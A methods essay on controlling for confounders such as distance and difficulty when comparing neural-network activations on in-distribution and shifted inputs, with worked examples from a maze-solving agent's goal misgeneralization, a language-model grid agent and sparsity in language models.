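Exact matches are rare when a covariate is continuous. *Causal Inference without Balance Checking* (Iacus, King and Porro, 2012) recommends coarsened exact matching, which uses temporary bins. Following the steps in King's *Matching without Balance Checking*, the researcher first coarsens each covariate, for example from years of schooling to the level completed. The researcher then sorts the inputs into cells with identical coarsened values, drops any cell that lacks inputs from one of the sets, and analyses the original values with weights for the size of the cells. In the example, both cells are kept and the shifted mix again gives 0.09.

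With a single covariate, coarsened exact matching is the same as stratification. Iacus and colleagues favor it because the bin widths limit in advance how much matched inputs can differ on each covariate. Narrowing the bins for one covariate doesn't loosen the limits on the others. With most other matching methods, the researcher sets the number of matches first and finds out afterwards how good they are.

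Nearest-neighbour matching needs no bins. For each shifted input in turn, the researcher finds the unused in-distribution input with the closest covariates and accepts the pair only if the difference is within a set limit, called the caliper. The result can depend on the order in which the shifted inputs are matched. Suppose two shifted inputs are 10 and 12 steps from the goal, two in-distribution inputs are 11 and 14 steps away, and the caliper is 2. Starting with the input at 10 gives two pairs, 10 with 11 and 12 with 14. Starting with the input at 12 gives only one, because 12 is matched with 11 and the remaining input at 14 is too far from 10. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* (2025) warns that the order can matter in a single dataset even if it makes little difference on average. A cautious researcher would repeat the matching in several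 random orders.

The caliper also determines how much confounding remains. Austin's *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means* reports earlier calculations for a single continuous confounder with a linear effect. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99 percent of the bias, 0.6 removed 89 percent and 1.0 removed 74 percent.

A larger pool of candidates improves the matches. In a simulation that Rosenbaum and Rubin report, 50 treated units differed from the controls by one standard deviation on average. Matching removed 67 percent of the bias with 100 potential controls and 90 percent with 200. Interpretability researchers can often benefit from this by computing covariates for a very large pool of inputs and running the network only on the matched ones.

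### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every input but counts some more than others. To give the in-distribution set the shifted set's covariates, each in-distribution input with covariate value c gets the weight

w(c) = p(C=c | S=1) / p(C=c | S=0).

This is the share of such inputs in the shifted set divided by their share in the in-distribution set. Near inputs get 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and far inputs get 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The in-distribution average moves from 0.84 to

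(800 × 0.25 × 0.90 + 200 × 4 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.66.

The shifted average stays at 0.57, so the drop is 0.09. Stratification under the shifted mix must give the same drop, because the two methods add up the same terms in a different order.

The cost is precision. The 200 far inputs now carry 80 percent of the weight, so chance variation among them has a large effect on the result. The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

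(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 3,250 ≈ 308.

If every measurement has the same variance, the weighted average of 1,000 inputs is only as precise as an unweighted average of 308. Its standard error is about 1.8 times that of an unweighted average of all 1,000.

The remedy is to collect more of the scarce inputs. Adding 600 far in-distribution inputs would raise the effective sample size from 308 to about 1,176. Adding 600 inputs with the original mix of distances would raise it to only about 492.

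The table compares the methods, assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 within each bin.

| Method | Inputs used | Population described | Drop | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratification, shifted mix | 2,000 | 20% near, 80% far | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| Reweighting to the shifted mix | 2,000 | 20% near, 80% far | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| Stratification, in-distribution mix | 2,000 | 80% near, 20% far | 0.06 | 0.013 |
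| One-to-one matching | 800 | 50% near, 50% far | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Stratification, equal weights | 2,000 | 50% near, 50% far | 0.075 | 0.011 |

The answers differ because the shift's effect is twice as large far from the goal as near it. The last two rows describe the same population, but matching is less precise because it discarded 1,200 inputs. This makes matching a poor choice when bins are available. It is more useful when covariates are continuous or when running the network takes a lot of compute.

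### Several covariates at once

Stratifying on many covariates leaves few inputs in each cell. Ten covariates with two values each produce 1,024 cells, so a study of 2,000 inputs would average about two per cell. Most cells would probably lack either in-distribution or shifted inputs.

Rosenbaum and Rubin's solution was the propensity score, e(C) = P(S=1 | C), which reduces all the covariates to one number. They proved that among inputs with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in both sets. For example, 80 percent of inputs with a score of 0.8 are shifted, whatever their covariates. Within that group, the covariates give no further information about which set an input came from, so their distribution must be the same in both sets. Therefore, if adjusting for the full covariates is enough to remove confounding and overlap holds, adjusting for the score alone is enough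 too.

In practice the researcher has to estimate the score, usually with logistic regression, which models log(e / (1 − e)) as a weighted sum of the covariates. The researcher can then match on the estimated score, stratify on it, or convert it into weights:

w = e / (1 − e) × (number of in-distribution inputs / number of shifted inputs).

In the example, e is 0.2 near the goal and 0.8 far from it, which gives the weights 0.25 and 4 again.

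Stratifying on the propensity score can balance many covariates with few bins. Rosenbaum and Rubin tried this on 1,515 heart patients. Of these, 590 had bypass surgery and the rest had drug treatment, and the two groups differed on all 74 covariates. Within five equal bins of the estimated score, the groups were more alike than we would expect from random assignment. The median F statistic, which measures how clearly two groups differ, fell from 10.9 to 0.2. The method is now common in research on text, and five of the 13 applications that Keith and colleagues list combine stratification with propensity scores.

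The alternative is to match on the covariates directly, using a distance that combines them. The Mahalanobis distance between inputs i and j is

√((cᵢ − cⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (cᵢ − cⱼ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates. It measures differences relative to how much each covariate usually varies, and avoids counting correlated covariates twice. Rosenbaum and Rubin found that it can try too hard to match a rare yes-or-no covariate, at the expense of the others. It also takes no account of how strongly each covariate affects the measurement, so a researcher who knows that length matters more than punctuation has to build that in.

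### Checking balance

None of these procedures guarantees that the sets end up alike on every covariate, so the researcher has to check. The usual statistic is the standardised mean difference, which Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, defines for each covariate as

d = (mean in shifted set − mean in in-distribution set) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two sets. Coding near as 0 and far as 1, the example has means of 0.8 and 0.2 and a variance of 0.16 in both sets, so d = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After matching or reweighting, the means are equal and d is 0.

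A common rule accepts absolute values of d up to 0.1, but other researchers allow 0.25, and there is no consensus on a threshold. Neither threshold accounts for how strongly the covariate affects the measurement. In the example, a remaining d of 0.1 would mean a difference of 4 percentage points in the share of far inputs. Since distance changes the in-distribution measurement by 0.30, that difference would leave a spurious drop of 0.012. This would be tolerable for an effect of 0.09, but it would be larger than an effect of 0.01.

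With only 50 inputs in each set, d has a standard deviation of about 0.2 even under random assignment, so it would exceed 0.1 more often than not. Equal means can hide other differences. If every in-distribution input is 15 steps from the goal, while half the shifted inputs are at 5 steps and half at 25, then d is 0. Comparing variances would reveal the difference. Iacus and colleagues complain that published studies typically compare only means, if they check balance at all, and ignore variances, ranges and combinations of covariates.

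Averages over many covariates can also hide imbalance. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated conversations between language models and users modelled on Reddit accounts. They compared users who had posted about delusional experiences with users who had not, and estimated propensity scores from 459 covariates, 384 of which were the coordinates of an embedding. They tried three to ten strata and chose seven, which gave the best balance. The average absolute d fell from 0.30 to 0.10, but the groups could still differ greatly on a few covariates that matter.

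Balancing the propensity score does not ensure balance on each covariate either. In *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers*, caliper matching reduced the standardised difference in the (log-transformed) propensity score from 1.02 to 0.00, but the difference in one covariate, irritation, rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

### The dispute over matching on propensity scores

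King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that such failures are built into the method. If both length and difficulty raise the score, a long easy prompt can have the same score as a short hard one, and propensity-score matching treats them as a perfect pair. Tightening the caliper removes the worst pairs at first. Once the remaining scores are nearly equal, though, small differences in score are almost unrelated to how similar two inputs are, so tightening it further is close to deleting inputs at random. This leaves smaller sets, which differ more by chance.

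They demonstrated this with simulated data in which 100 treated and 100 control units had two covariates and the true effect was known. At each caliper, they estimated the effect with 512 regression models. As they tightened the caliper on the propensity score, the spread among the 512 estimates first fell and then rose steeply. With Mahalanobis matching, the spread kept falling. They also reanalysed published studies of civic education in Kenya and of foreign aid. In both, tightening the propensity score caliper made the covariates less balanced from the start.

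Wan replies that King and Nielsen mismeasured both imbalance and bias. They measured imbalance as an absolute distance, which grows whenever a sample shrinks, even if the differences are as likely to go one way as the other. They measured bias by taking the largest of the 512 estimates, but the largest estimate is biased under any design. Wan simulated 5,000 samples of 1,500 units with five covariates. The absolute distance rose once the caliper fell below 0.2 standard deviations, but the signed difference in the covariate Wan tracked averaged close to zero. Even regression models that left out relevant covariates gave nearly unbiased estimates at that caliper.

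Other replies concern how much the paradox matters in practice. Ripollone, Huybrechts and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of the propensity score matching paradox in pharmacoepidemiology*, tested it on insurance claims. According to Fukui (2023), in *Evaluating Different Covariate Balancing Methods*, they also saw balance worsen under very strict calipers, but standard calipers gave close to the best balance. Fukui also ran simulations with 10,000 samples of 2,500 observations. Under extreme settings, balance worsened in the same way with the methods that King and Nielsen prefer, and with weighting. Ordinary regression on the covariates reduced bias about as well as any of these methods.

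Wan is right that a strict caliper does not bias the estimate, but a researcher has only one dataset, and positive and negative errors that cancel over 5,000 samples don't cancel in one. Fukui raises this objection to another reply that averaged signed errors, and it also applies to Wan's averages. King and Nielsen's assumption that researchers report the largest of 512 estimates is harsh, though researchers have similar freedom in an interpretability study with dozens of layers and several summaries to choose from. The sensible course is to use a moderate caliper, check each covariate separately, and choose the layer and the measurement before seeing the results. Matching exactly on the most important covariate before using the score also helps, although King and Nielsen warn that the paradox then appears sooner.

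### When overlap fails

Now remove the 200 far inputs from the in-distribution set. Its average rises to 0.90 and the raw drop to 0.33.

No in-distribution inputs are far from the goal, so stratification has no in-distribution average for the far bin. Exact and coarsened matching discard all 800 far shifted inputs and return 0.05, the drop near the goal. The propensity score of far inputs is 1, so the formula for their weights divides by zero. Reweighting can still fail without warning, because there are no far in-distribution inputs to weight. The 800 near in-distribution inputs all get a weight of 0.2, which leaves the adjusted drop at the raw value of 0.33. The researcher can catch this by checking whether the weights average 1 before any rescaling; here they average 0.2.

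A more sophisticated method would not help. Two networks could give identical measurements on every input in the data but differ on far in-distribution inputs, which nobody has run, with one averaging 0.60 and the other 0.50. The shift would then cause a drop of 0.10 on far inputs in the first network and none in the second. Any calculation based on the data must return the same answer for both networks, so it will be wrong for at least one. The researcher knows only that the missing average lies between 0 and 1, so the drop for the whole shifted set could be anything from −0.39 to 0.41, and even its sign is unknown.

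Iacus and colleagues list three options for this situation. The researcher can give up on the estimate, limit the claim to inputs that have matches, or use a model to extrapolate. In the example, the limited claim is a drop of 0.05 on near inputs, which are 20 percent of the shifted set. Extrapolation relies on an assumption about the missing matches. If a line fitted to the near inputs predicts an in-distribution average of 0.70 far from the goal, the drop there is 0.20, and the drop for the whole shifted set becomes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17, almost twice the 0.09 that the full data gave. Iacus and colleagues suggest estimating the matched and extrapolated parts separately, which lets readers see how much of the result depends on the extrapolation model.

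Interpretability researchers can often do better by generating the missing inputs. If far starting positions are rare in the training distribution, the researcher can create a few hundred more. This does not help if the training distribution excludes them, because any input with a far starting position is then a shifted input.

Near-failures of overlap are harder to notice. Suppose the in-distribution set has 990 near inputs and 10 far ones. Each far input gets a weight of 80, and the effective sample size is about 16. Researchers often cap large weights in this situation, but capping brings back some of the confounding. With a cap of 10, far inputs make up a third of the weighted in-distribution set instead of 80 percent. The set's weighted average is then 0.80, and the estimated drop is 0.23 instead of 0.09. The capped estimate will have a smaller standard error and look more trustworthy,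 although most of the estimated drop comes from distance.

### Activation vectors and probes

The weights and pairs depend only on the covariates, so a researcher can compute them once and use them for every unit and layer. For whole activation vectors, the adjusted difference is the average shifted vector minus the weighted average in-distribution vector. Any later step that uses the in-distribution set, such as computing a covariance matrix or the main directions of variation, needs the same weights.

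Noise makes a difference vector longer on average, because the squared errors in its coordinates add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, each with a variance of 1, and the shift has no effect. With 1,000 inputs in each set, the squared length of the difference is still 4,096 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 8.2 on average. Reweighting one set to an effective sample size of 308 raises this to 4,096 × (1/1,000 + 1/308) ≈ 17.4, so an adjusted difference can be longer than the raw one purely because of the weights. To estimate the length expected from noise, the researcher can shuffle the labels "in-distribution" and "shifted" separately within the near inputs and within the far inputs, repeating the whole calculation for each of many shuffles.

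Probes raise a similar problem. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell the two sets apart. A probe that only detects distance, and answers "shifted" whenever the agent is far from the goal, is right for 800 inputs in each set, or 80 percent. To remove this shortcut, the researcher puts the weights into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = Σ wᵢ × ℓ(prediction for input i, label of input i) / Σ wᵢ.

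Here ℓ is the penalty for a single prediction, and shifted inputs have a weight of 1. Under these weights, both sets are 20 percent near and 80 percent far, and the distance rule scores 50 percent, which is chance. The test set needs the same correction, because otherwise distance would still raise the score of a probe that relies partly on it.

Weights can also help when a researcher trains a probe on in-distribution inputs to read a property, such as the agent's next move, and then applies it to shifted inputs. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data, the best weights are the ratio of the two covariate distributions if the model has the wrong form, and equal weights if it has the right form. A linear probe is usually an approximation, which favours weighting. With few inputs, however,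 the loss in effective sample size may outweigh the benefit.

Weighting the loss can also have almost no effect. A linear probe on 4,096 units can usually classify 2,000 training inputs perfectly. Its training loss can then approach zero under any weights, so the weights barely affect what the probe learns. A penalty on large coefficients makes the weights matter again. The researcher can also train on a matched subset, in which distance no longer predicts the label. Copying scarce inputs has the same effect on the loss as weighting them, but it must come after the split into training and test data. Otherwise copies of the same input can end up in both and inflate the probe's test accuracy.

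### What to report

Readers need to know which covariates the researcher adjusted for and how they were measured, since errors in measuring a covariate leave some of its confounding in place. They also need the bin edges, the caliper and any cap on the weights. The report should give the balance on each covariate before and after the correction. King and Nielsen recommend plotting imbalance against the number of discarded inputs, which would show whether stricter matching was still reducing imbalance. For reweighting, the effective sample size and the largest weight serve a similar purpose.

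Studies should report the number of discarded inputs separately for each set, because losing in-distribution inputs mainly reduces precision, while losing shifted inputs changes which question the comparison answers. Shimgekar and colleagues dropped one of their seven strata because it had too few control users. They give the number of users with delusion-related posts as 1,166 both before and after, so readers cannot tell whether the dropped stratum contained any of them. They also report the results without matching, which is good practice. Matching raised the estimated effect from about 1.5–1.6 standard deviations to 2.1–2.2.

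The target population should appear in the same sentence as the result, as in "a drop of 0.09 for inputs with the shifted set's mix of distances". When there are only a few bins, the researcher can also publish the average and the number of inputs in each. In the near/far example, a reader can use the four averages and four counts to calculate the raw drop and the adjusted drop for any mix of distances.

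## Distance to the goal in navigation agents

The near/far example has a real counterpart in maze-solving agents. Researchers have studied these agents channel by channel, and they can compute exactly how far an agent is from any square. One researcher found a striking difference between in-distribution and shifted mazes, and noted that distance might account for part of it.

### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the region where the cheese could appear from a single square in the top-right corner to a block 16 squares wide. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. A larger training region made correct behaviour more likely, but the agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. Later interpretability work concentrates on the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares,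 so the shifted mazes are those with the cheese outside that region.

The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small colour image of the whole maze as input. The mazes measure up to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The agent's move there shows which of the two it is heading for.

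### Channel 121

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* compares two mazes that differ in the position of one wall. In the first, the agent must go up to reach the cheese, and in the second it must go right. The author found the largest difference in activations between the two in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer. Across eight mazes (the original pair and rotated copies), the channel's activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and to at most 10.4 in the other six.

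The author then generated 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 shifted mazes and put the agent on a random square from which it could move up. In both sets, the sum tended to be high when the path to the cheese led up. The pattern was much clearer in-distribution, where a sum above 30 meant the path almost certainly led up.

The main comparison uses only 25×25 mazes in which the agent is on the decision square and the sum exceeds 30, again with 1,000 mazes per set. A second comparison does the same for channel 73, which has high sums when the path to the cheese leads right. The figures in the table are percentages of mazes. "That way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

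| Channel and set | Cheese that way, agent goes | Cheese that way, agent doesn't | Corner that way, agent goes | Corner that way, agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121, in-distribution | 99.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 121, shifted | 34.7 | 4.4 | 60.4 | 0.5 |
| 73, in-distribution | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73, shifted | 33 | 0 | 65 | 2 |

In the in-distribution mazes, a high sum in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese was up, and the agent went up. In the shifted mazes, the agent still went up 95 percent of the time, although the cheese was up in only 39 percent. Where the cheese was not up, going up led to the corner. The result for channel 73 is even cleaner, because the agent went right in 98 percent of mazes in both sets.

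The author interprets this to mean that the network's final layers respond to a high sum in the same way in both sets, by moving the agent up, while the channel itself stops following the cheese. The table supports the claim about the final layers well, but it also contains a detail that the author does not discuss. In shifted mazes with a high sum in channel 121, the agent went up 99 percent of the time when the corner was up but only 89 percent when the cheese was, so something else in the network must also favour the corner.

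To test whether the channel affects behaviour, the author set all its activations to zero and ran the agent on 1,000 further mazes. These were 15×15 with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so going up was rarely useful. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of mazes with the channel zeroed and in 40 percent with it intact. In 15.7 percent of mazes only the modified agent succeeded, and in 3.5 percent only the original did. Chance differences between runs could not plausibly explain this gap.

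### What the footnote puts in doubt

In a footnote to the shifted results, the author warns that readers should probably discount the "extreme difference" between the two sets. In-distribution decision squares were closer on average to the cheese and the corner, and the author did not control for this.

Distance alone might explain the drop from 99.5 to 39 percent. The channel may follow the path to the cheese when the decision square is close to the cheese and become unreliable at long range, wherever the cheese is. It would then look nearly perfect on in-distribution mazes because they contain few long-range cases, and moving the cheese out of its usual region would have no effect of its own. The tables can't rule this out, so they don't establish how much of the drop comes from the shift.

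One version of the distance explanation, that the channel merely becomes noisy at long range, looks unlikely. If it were true, a high sum should sometimes occur when neither target is up, for instance when the cheese is to the left and the corner to the right. The author reports that this never happened in the mazes that passed the threshold. The channel was therefore still tracking one of the two targets, though distance might affect which one.

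The footnote's concern about distance does not apply to the zeroing test, because the author ran both versions of the agent on the same mazes, with the same distances. The test is good evidence that the channel affects where the agent goes. But every maze in it was shifted, so it does not compare the two sets and cannot explain why the channel behaves differently between them. The test also used 15×15 mazes rather than the 25×25 mazes in the tables, because the agent almost never reaches the bottom-right corner of the larger ones.

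### Selecting mazes by their activation

The threshold of 30 creates a separate problem. The author wanted to know what a high sum indicates, so the tables give the share of high-sum mazes in which the cheese is up. That share depends partly on how the channel responds and partly on how often the cheese is up in the first place. At a decision square with one of the two targets up, Bayes' rule gives

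odds(cheese up | sum > 30) = odds(cheese up) × P(sum > 30 | cheese up) / P(sum > 30 | corner up).

The first factor on the right is a property of the mazes, and the ratio after it describes the channel. In shifted mazes, the cheese is more often below and to the left of the decision square, which lowers the first factor even if the channel's response does not change.

Maze geometry cannot explain the whole result, however. For channel 121, the odds on the left are 99.5 to 0.5 in-distribution (about 199) and 39.1 to 60.9 under the shift (about 0.64). Geometry alone would have to change the odds roughly 300-fold, though this factor is imprecise because the 0.5 percent is only five mazes. In-distribution, the cheese would have to be up at nearly every decision square, which is impossible because the maze generator treats up and right alike. The channel's response must therefore differ between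 the sets, for whatever reason.

Selecting on the activation can also change the mix of distances, much as keeping only successful episodes does. If the sum tends to be higher when a target is near, the threshold will favour decision squares near the cheese or the corner. The selected shifted mazes look unusual, because the agent turned towards the cheese in about 35 percent of them, whereas the same network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of Mini and colleagues' shifted mazes. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the second includes smaller mazes, but reading the table as a general failure rate would be badly misleading.

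A better design would drop the threshold and compare the average sum when the cheese is up with the average sum when the corner is up. The difference is positive if the channel follows the cheese and negative if it follows the corner. This difference doesn't depend on how often each case occurs.

### Path length and straight-line distance

Holding distance fixed requires choosing how to measure it. An efficient maze-solver's behavior should depend only on the number of steps to the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested whether this agent's does, using 5,239 runs in shifted mazes with a decision square. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts from a single distance whether the agent will reach the cheese.

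| Distance used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, path | 75.4% |
| Cheese to corner, path | 73.2% |
| None (always predict success) | 71.4% |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to corner, path | 70.9% |

Agents reached the cheese less often when it was farther away by any of the first four measures. But path length and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are correlated at 0.886, so it is hard to tell which matters. In a regression on both, this correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1 / (1 − 0.886²), or about 4.7. Leaving out either one reduced the accuracy of the three-distance model from 82.4 percent to 81.9 or 81.7 percent.

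Correlations between distances can even reverse a coefficient's sign. An earlier regression by Mini and colleagues on four distances implied that the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The coefficient for that distance had the opposite sign when they used it alone. They later kept only the three distances whose coefficients had the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data.

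The evidence is stronger for path length than for straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues edited a maze by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. When they fitted the same model to 13 agents with different training regions, the coefficient for path length was negative in all of them, while the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. They suspect that both distances affect the agent's decisions but are more cautious about straight-line distance.

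A researcher who compares activations should therefore hold both path length and straight-line distance fixed. Matching on path length alone would leave considerable variation in straight-line distance. The two have a correlation of 0.886, so if their relationship is linear and equally tight throughout, the standard deviation of straight-line distance among mazes with the same path length would still be about 46 percent of its value across all mazes.

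Another way to separate path length from straight-line distance is to look at cases where they disagree. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with agents that receive their goal as an input and move around a U-shaped wall. In the paper's own method, distances between the network's representations had a rank correlation of 0.756 with path length and 0.690 with straight-line distance. These figures are too close to settle which one the network encodes. On pairs of positions where heading straight for the goal conflicts with the shortest route, moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first step 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 percent for an older method. The learned distances thus reflect the wall to some extent, but each agent learned from its own trajectories, so different training data may explain part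 of the gap between the methods.

### The missing re-analysis

The channel 121 comparison would be easy to redo with distance held fixed. The researcher would generate a large pool of mazes, measure the path length and straight-line distance from each decision square to the cheese, and group the mazes into cells by both distances and maze size. Within each cell, they would calculate how much higher the channel's sum is when the cheese is up than when the corner is up, and compare the result between in-distribution and shifted mazes. Four bins for path length, three for straight-line distance and three for maze size would give 36 cells. Running 200 mazes per cell from each set would take 14,400 passes through a small network, which requires little compute.

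Every maze in the original tables was 25×25, so maze size was not a confounder there. It still belongs in the re-analysis because distances grow with size and the zeroing test used smaller mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) avoids the issue by using a version of the task with mazes of a single size, but that version also places walls at random, so its results may not carry over to the original agent.

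Binning by distance can also reveal differences that an overall average would hide. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures how well a representation preserves shortest-path distances, both overall and within each quarter of the distance range. A representation that only separates near from far can score well overall but badly within the quarters. Similarly, channel 121 might track the cheese at short range in both sets and differ between them only at long range.

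The serious difficulty is overlap. In training, the cheese is at most four squares to the left of the corner and four squares below it. The straight-line distance between them is therefore at most √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 squares, and the decision square's distances to the two targets can't differ by more than that. Under the shift, they can differ by more than 20. Some combinations thus never occur in-distribution:

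| Decision square (straight-line distance) | In-distribution mazes | Shifted mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Near both targets | Usual | Only if the cheese is fairly close to the corner |
| Far from both | Rare | Possible |
| Near the cheese, far from the corner | Impossible | Possible |
| Far from the cheese, near the corner | Impossible | Possible |

Matching on distance to the cheese alone would conceal this. It would pair a shifted maze whose decision square is near the cheese but far from the corner with an in-distribution maze whose decision square is near both. If the agent is really heading for the corner, the researcher has matched on distance to the wrong goal. Matching on distance to the corner alone assumes that the corner is the goal. Either choice presupposes which goal the agent pursues, which is part of what the study is trying to find out. Matching on both distances avoids the assumption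 but discards every shifted maze in the last two rows, which are the mazes where the two targets are most clearly separated.

The second row is the most useful. An in-distribution maze can have a decision square far from both targets if two long routes lead from that square to the same corner of the maze. Such mazes are rare, but the researcher can keep generating mazes until there are enough. If channel 121 still follows the cheese almost perfectly in them, long range alone does not make it unreliable, and the concern in the footnote mostly disappears. If it often follows the corner instead, distance explains much of the original result. The researcher can't test this with the existing behavioural data, because Mini and colleagues discarded every maze with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares.

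A researcher could also keep the mazes fixed and change the agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares. A maze with the cheese ten squares to the left of the corner is in-distribution for that agent and shifted for the 5×5 agent, but the distances are the same for both. The researcher would first have to find the channels in the second network that correspond to "up" and "right". The second agent may also be better at mazes in general, so this comparison would complement the binned one rather than replace it.

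### A language model in grid worlds

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the size and layout of their mazes. Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that receives a grid as text, with one token per square, and chooses one move at a time. They used five grid sizes from 7×7 to 15×15 and six obstacle densities, from open rooms to mazes without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. The study has no in-distribution set to compare with a shifted one, but it shows how strongly these covariates affect an agent and how they become entangled.

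The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent without obstacles to 66.6 percent at the highest obstacle density. It also fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal, up to about 20 steps. But larger and denser grids have longer paths. When Arghal and colleagues held size and density fixed, distance had a significant effect only on the larger grids. If they had recorded only distance, they would have attributed to it effects that were partly due to size and density.

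Even the remaining effect of distance may partly reflect which runs the data come from. An agent that gets lost makes many moves far from the goal and may never get near it, so moves close to the goal come disproportionately from successful runs. Placing the agent at chosen distances and recording only its first move would remove this problem.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal. These changes preserve size, density and path length, so the grids in each pair match exactly on all three. Over 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. This suggests that the agent has no strong preference for particular directions, unlike the maze agent, which learned to prefer one corner.

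A small neural network, trained as a probe to identify the contents of each square from the activations, was right for about 70 percent of squares. On 11×11 grids it was right for 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The probes located the agent and the goal less precisely on larger grids, though on average still within two squares of the true positions. Accuracy at identifying squares fell from 75 percent using activations from before the model's written reasoning to 60 percent using activations from afterwards, while accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. A comparison between two sets of inputs would therefore also need to use activations from the same stage of reasoning.

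Other probes estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of about three, and explained 36 to 47 percent of the variance. Distance could therefore confound a comparison of this agent's activations. Some of the probes' accuracy may come from grid size, because a probe that detects a 15×15 grid could predict a long path from that alone. Testing the probes separately on each grid size would show how much.

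Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the agent's mistakes make sense given what the probes recovered. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The figure fell from 88.4 percent at the lowest density with any mistakes to 37.4 percent at the highest. The probes were poor at detecting walls, which matter most in dense mazes, so the decline may come from probe errors rather than from the agent acting less consistently on its beliefs.

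The causal evidence is weaker than for channel 121. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place and a different move was correct. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers always did. They used only 7×7 grids on which the model chose correctly in both versions, which kept failures out of the comparison but restricted it to the easiest mazes. The probes show that individual layers contain information about position and distance, but no experiment has yet shown that the model's moves depend on any single layer.

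## Task difficulty and sparsity in language models

Unlike distance in a maze, which is easy to compute exactly, difficulty for a language model has several definitions and only rough measures. It also tends to rise with unfamiliarity, and one recent finding depends on telling the two apart. Jin and colleagues report that a language model's last hidden state (the activation of its final layer at the last token of the prompt) becomes sparser as inputs get harder.

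The two versions of the paper frame this finding differently. The first, from March 2026, measures difficulty as the degree of distribution shift, which makes the two a single quantity. The September 2026 revision focuses on difficulty and uses facts that require unseen combinations of rules as a proxy for it. The difference matters for using sparsity to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a detector that tracks difficulty would also flag hard problems of a familiar kind.

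### Top-k Energy

Top-k Energy is the share of a vector's summed squares that comes from its largest k percent of coordinates.

In an invented example, a hidden state has 20 coordinates: a 4, a −3, and eighteen that are each 1 or −1. Their squares add up to 16 + 9 + 18 = 43. Five percent of 20 is one, so Top-5% Energy is the largest square divided by the total, 16/43, or 37 percent. Top-10% Energy uses the two largest squares and is 25/43, or 58 percent. If all 20 coordinates had the same nonzero absolute value, the two figures would be 5 and 10 percent.

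Top-k Energy can rise for different reasons. In the example, Top-5% Energy rises to 54 percent if the eighteen small numbers halve, but also if they stay the same and the 4 grows to about 5.7. Jin and colleagues interpret higher values as the model concentrating its computation in specialised subspaces, but a single coordinate getting larger can produce the same values.

A useful baseline is a long vector of independent draws from a normal distribution, which has a Top-5% Energy of about 28 percent even though nobody would call it sparse.

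Jin and colleagues also use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and treat a lower norm as a sign of greater sparsity. Unlike Top-k Energy, the ℓ1 norm also falls when every entry shrinks by the same factor.

### Tests on existing models

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to 5. In all three models that Jin and colleagues tested on it, Top-10% Energy rose with difficulty and the ℓ1 norm fell. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy correlated with Top-10% Energy at −0.915 and with the ℓ1 norm at 0.897. The revised paper adds 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a larger collection.

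In another test, Jin and colleagues added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic disciplines and has ten options per question. They raised the number of options to 15 and then 20 by adding altered versions of existing wrong options, for example with a sign flipped. In Qwen2.5-3B, all five sparsity measures indicated greater sparsity with each increase, in nearly every discipline. Four more models showed the same pattern on average.

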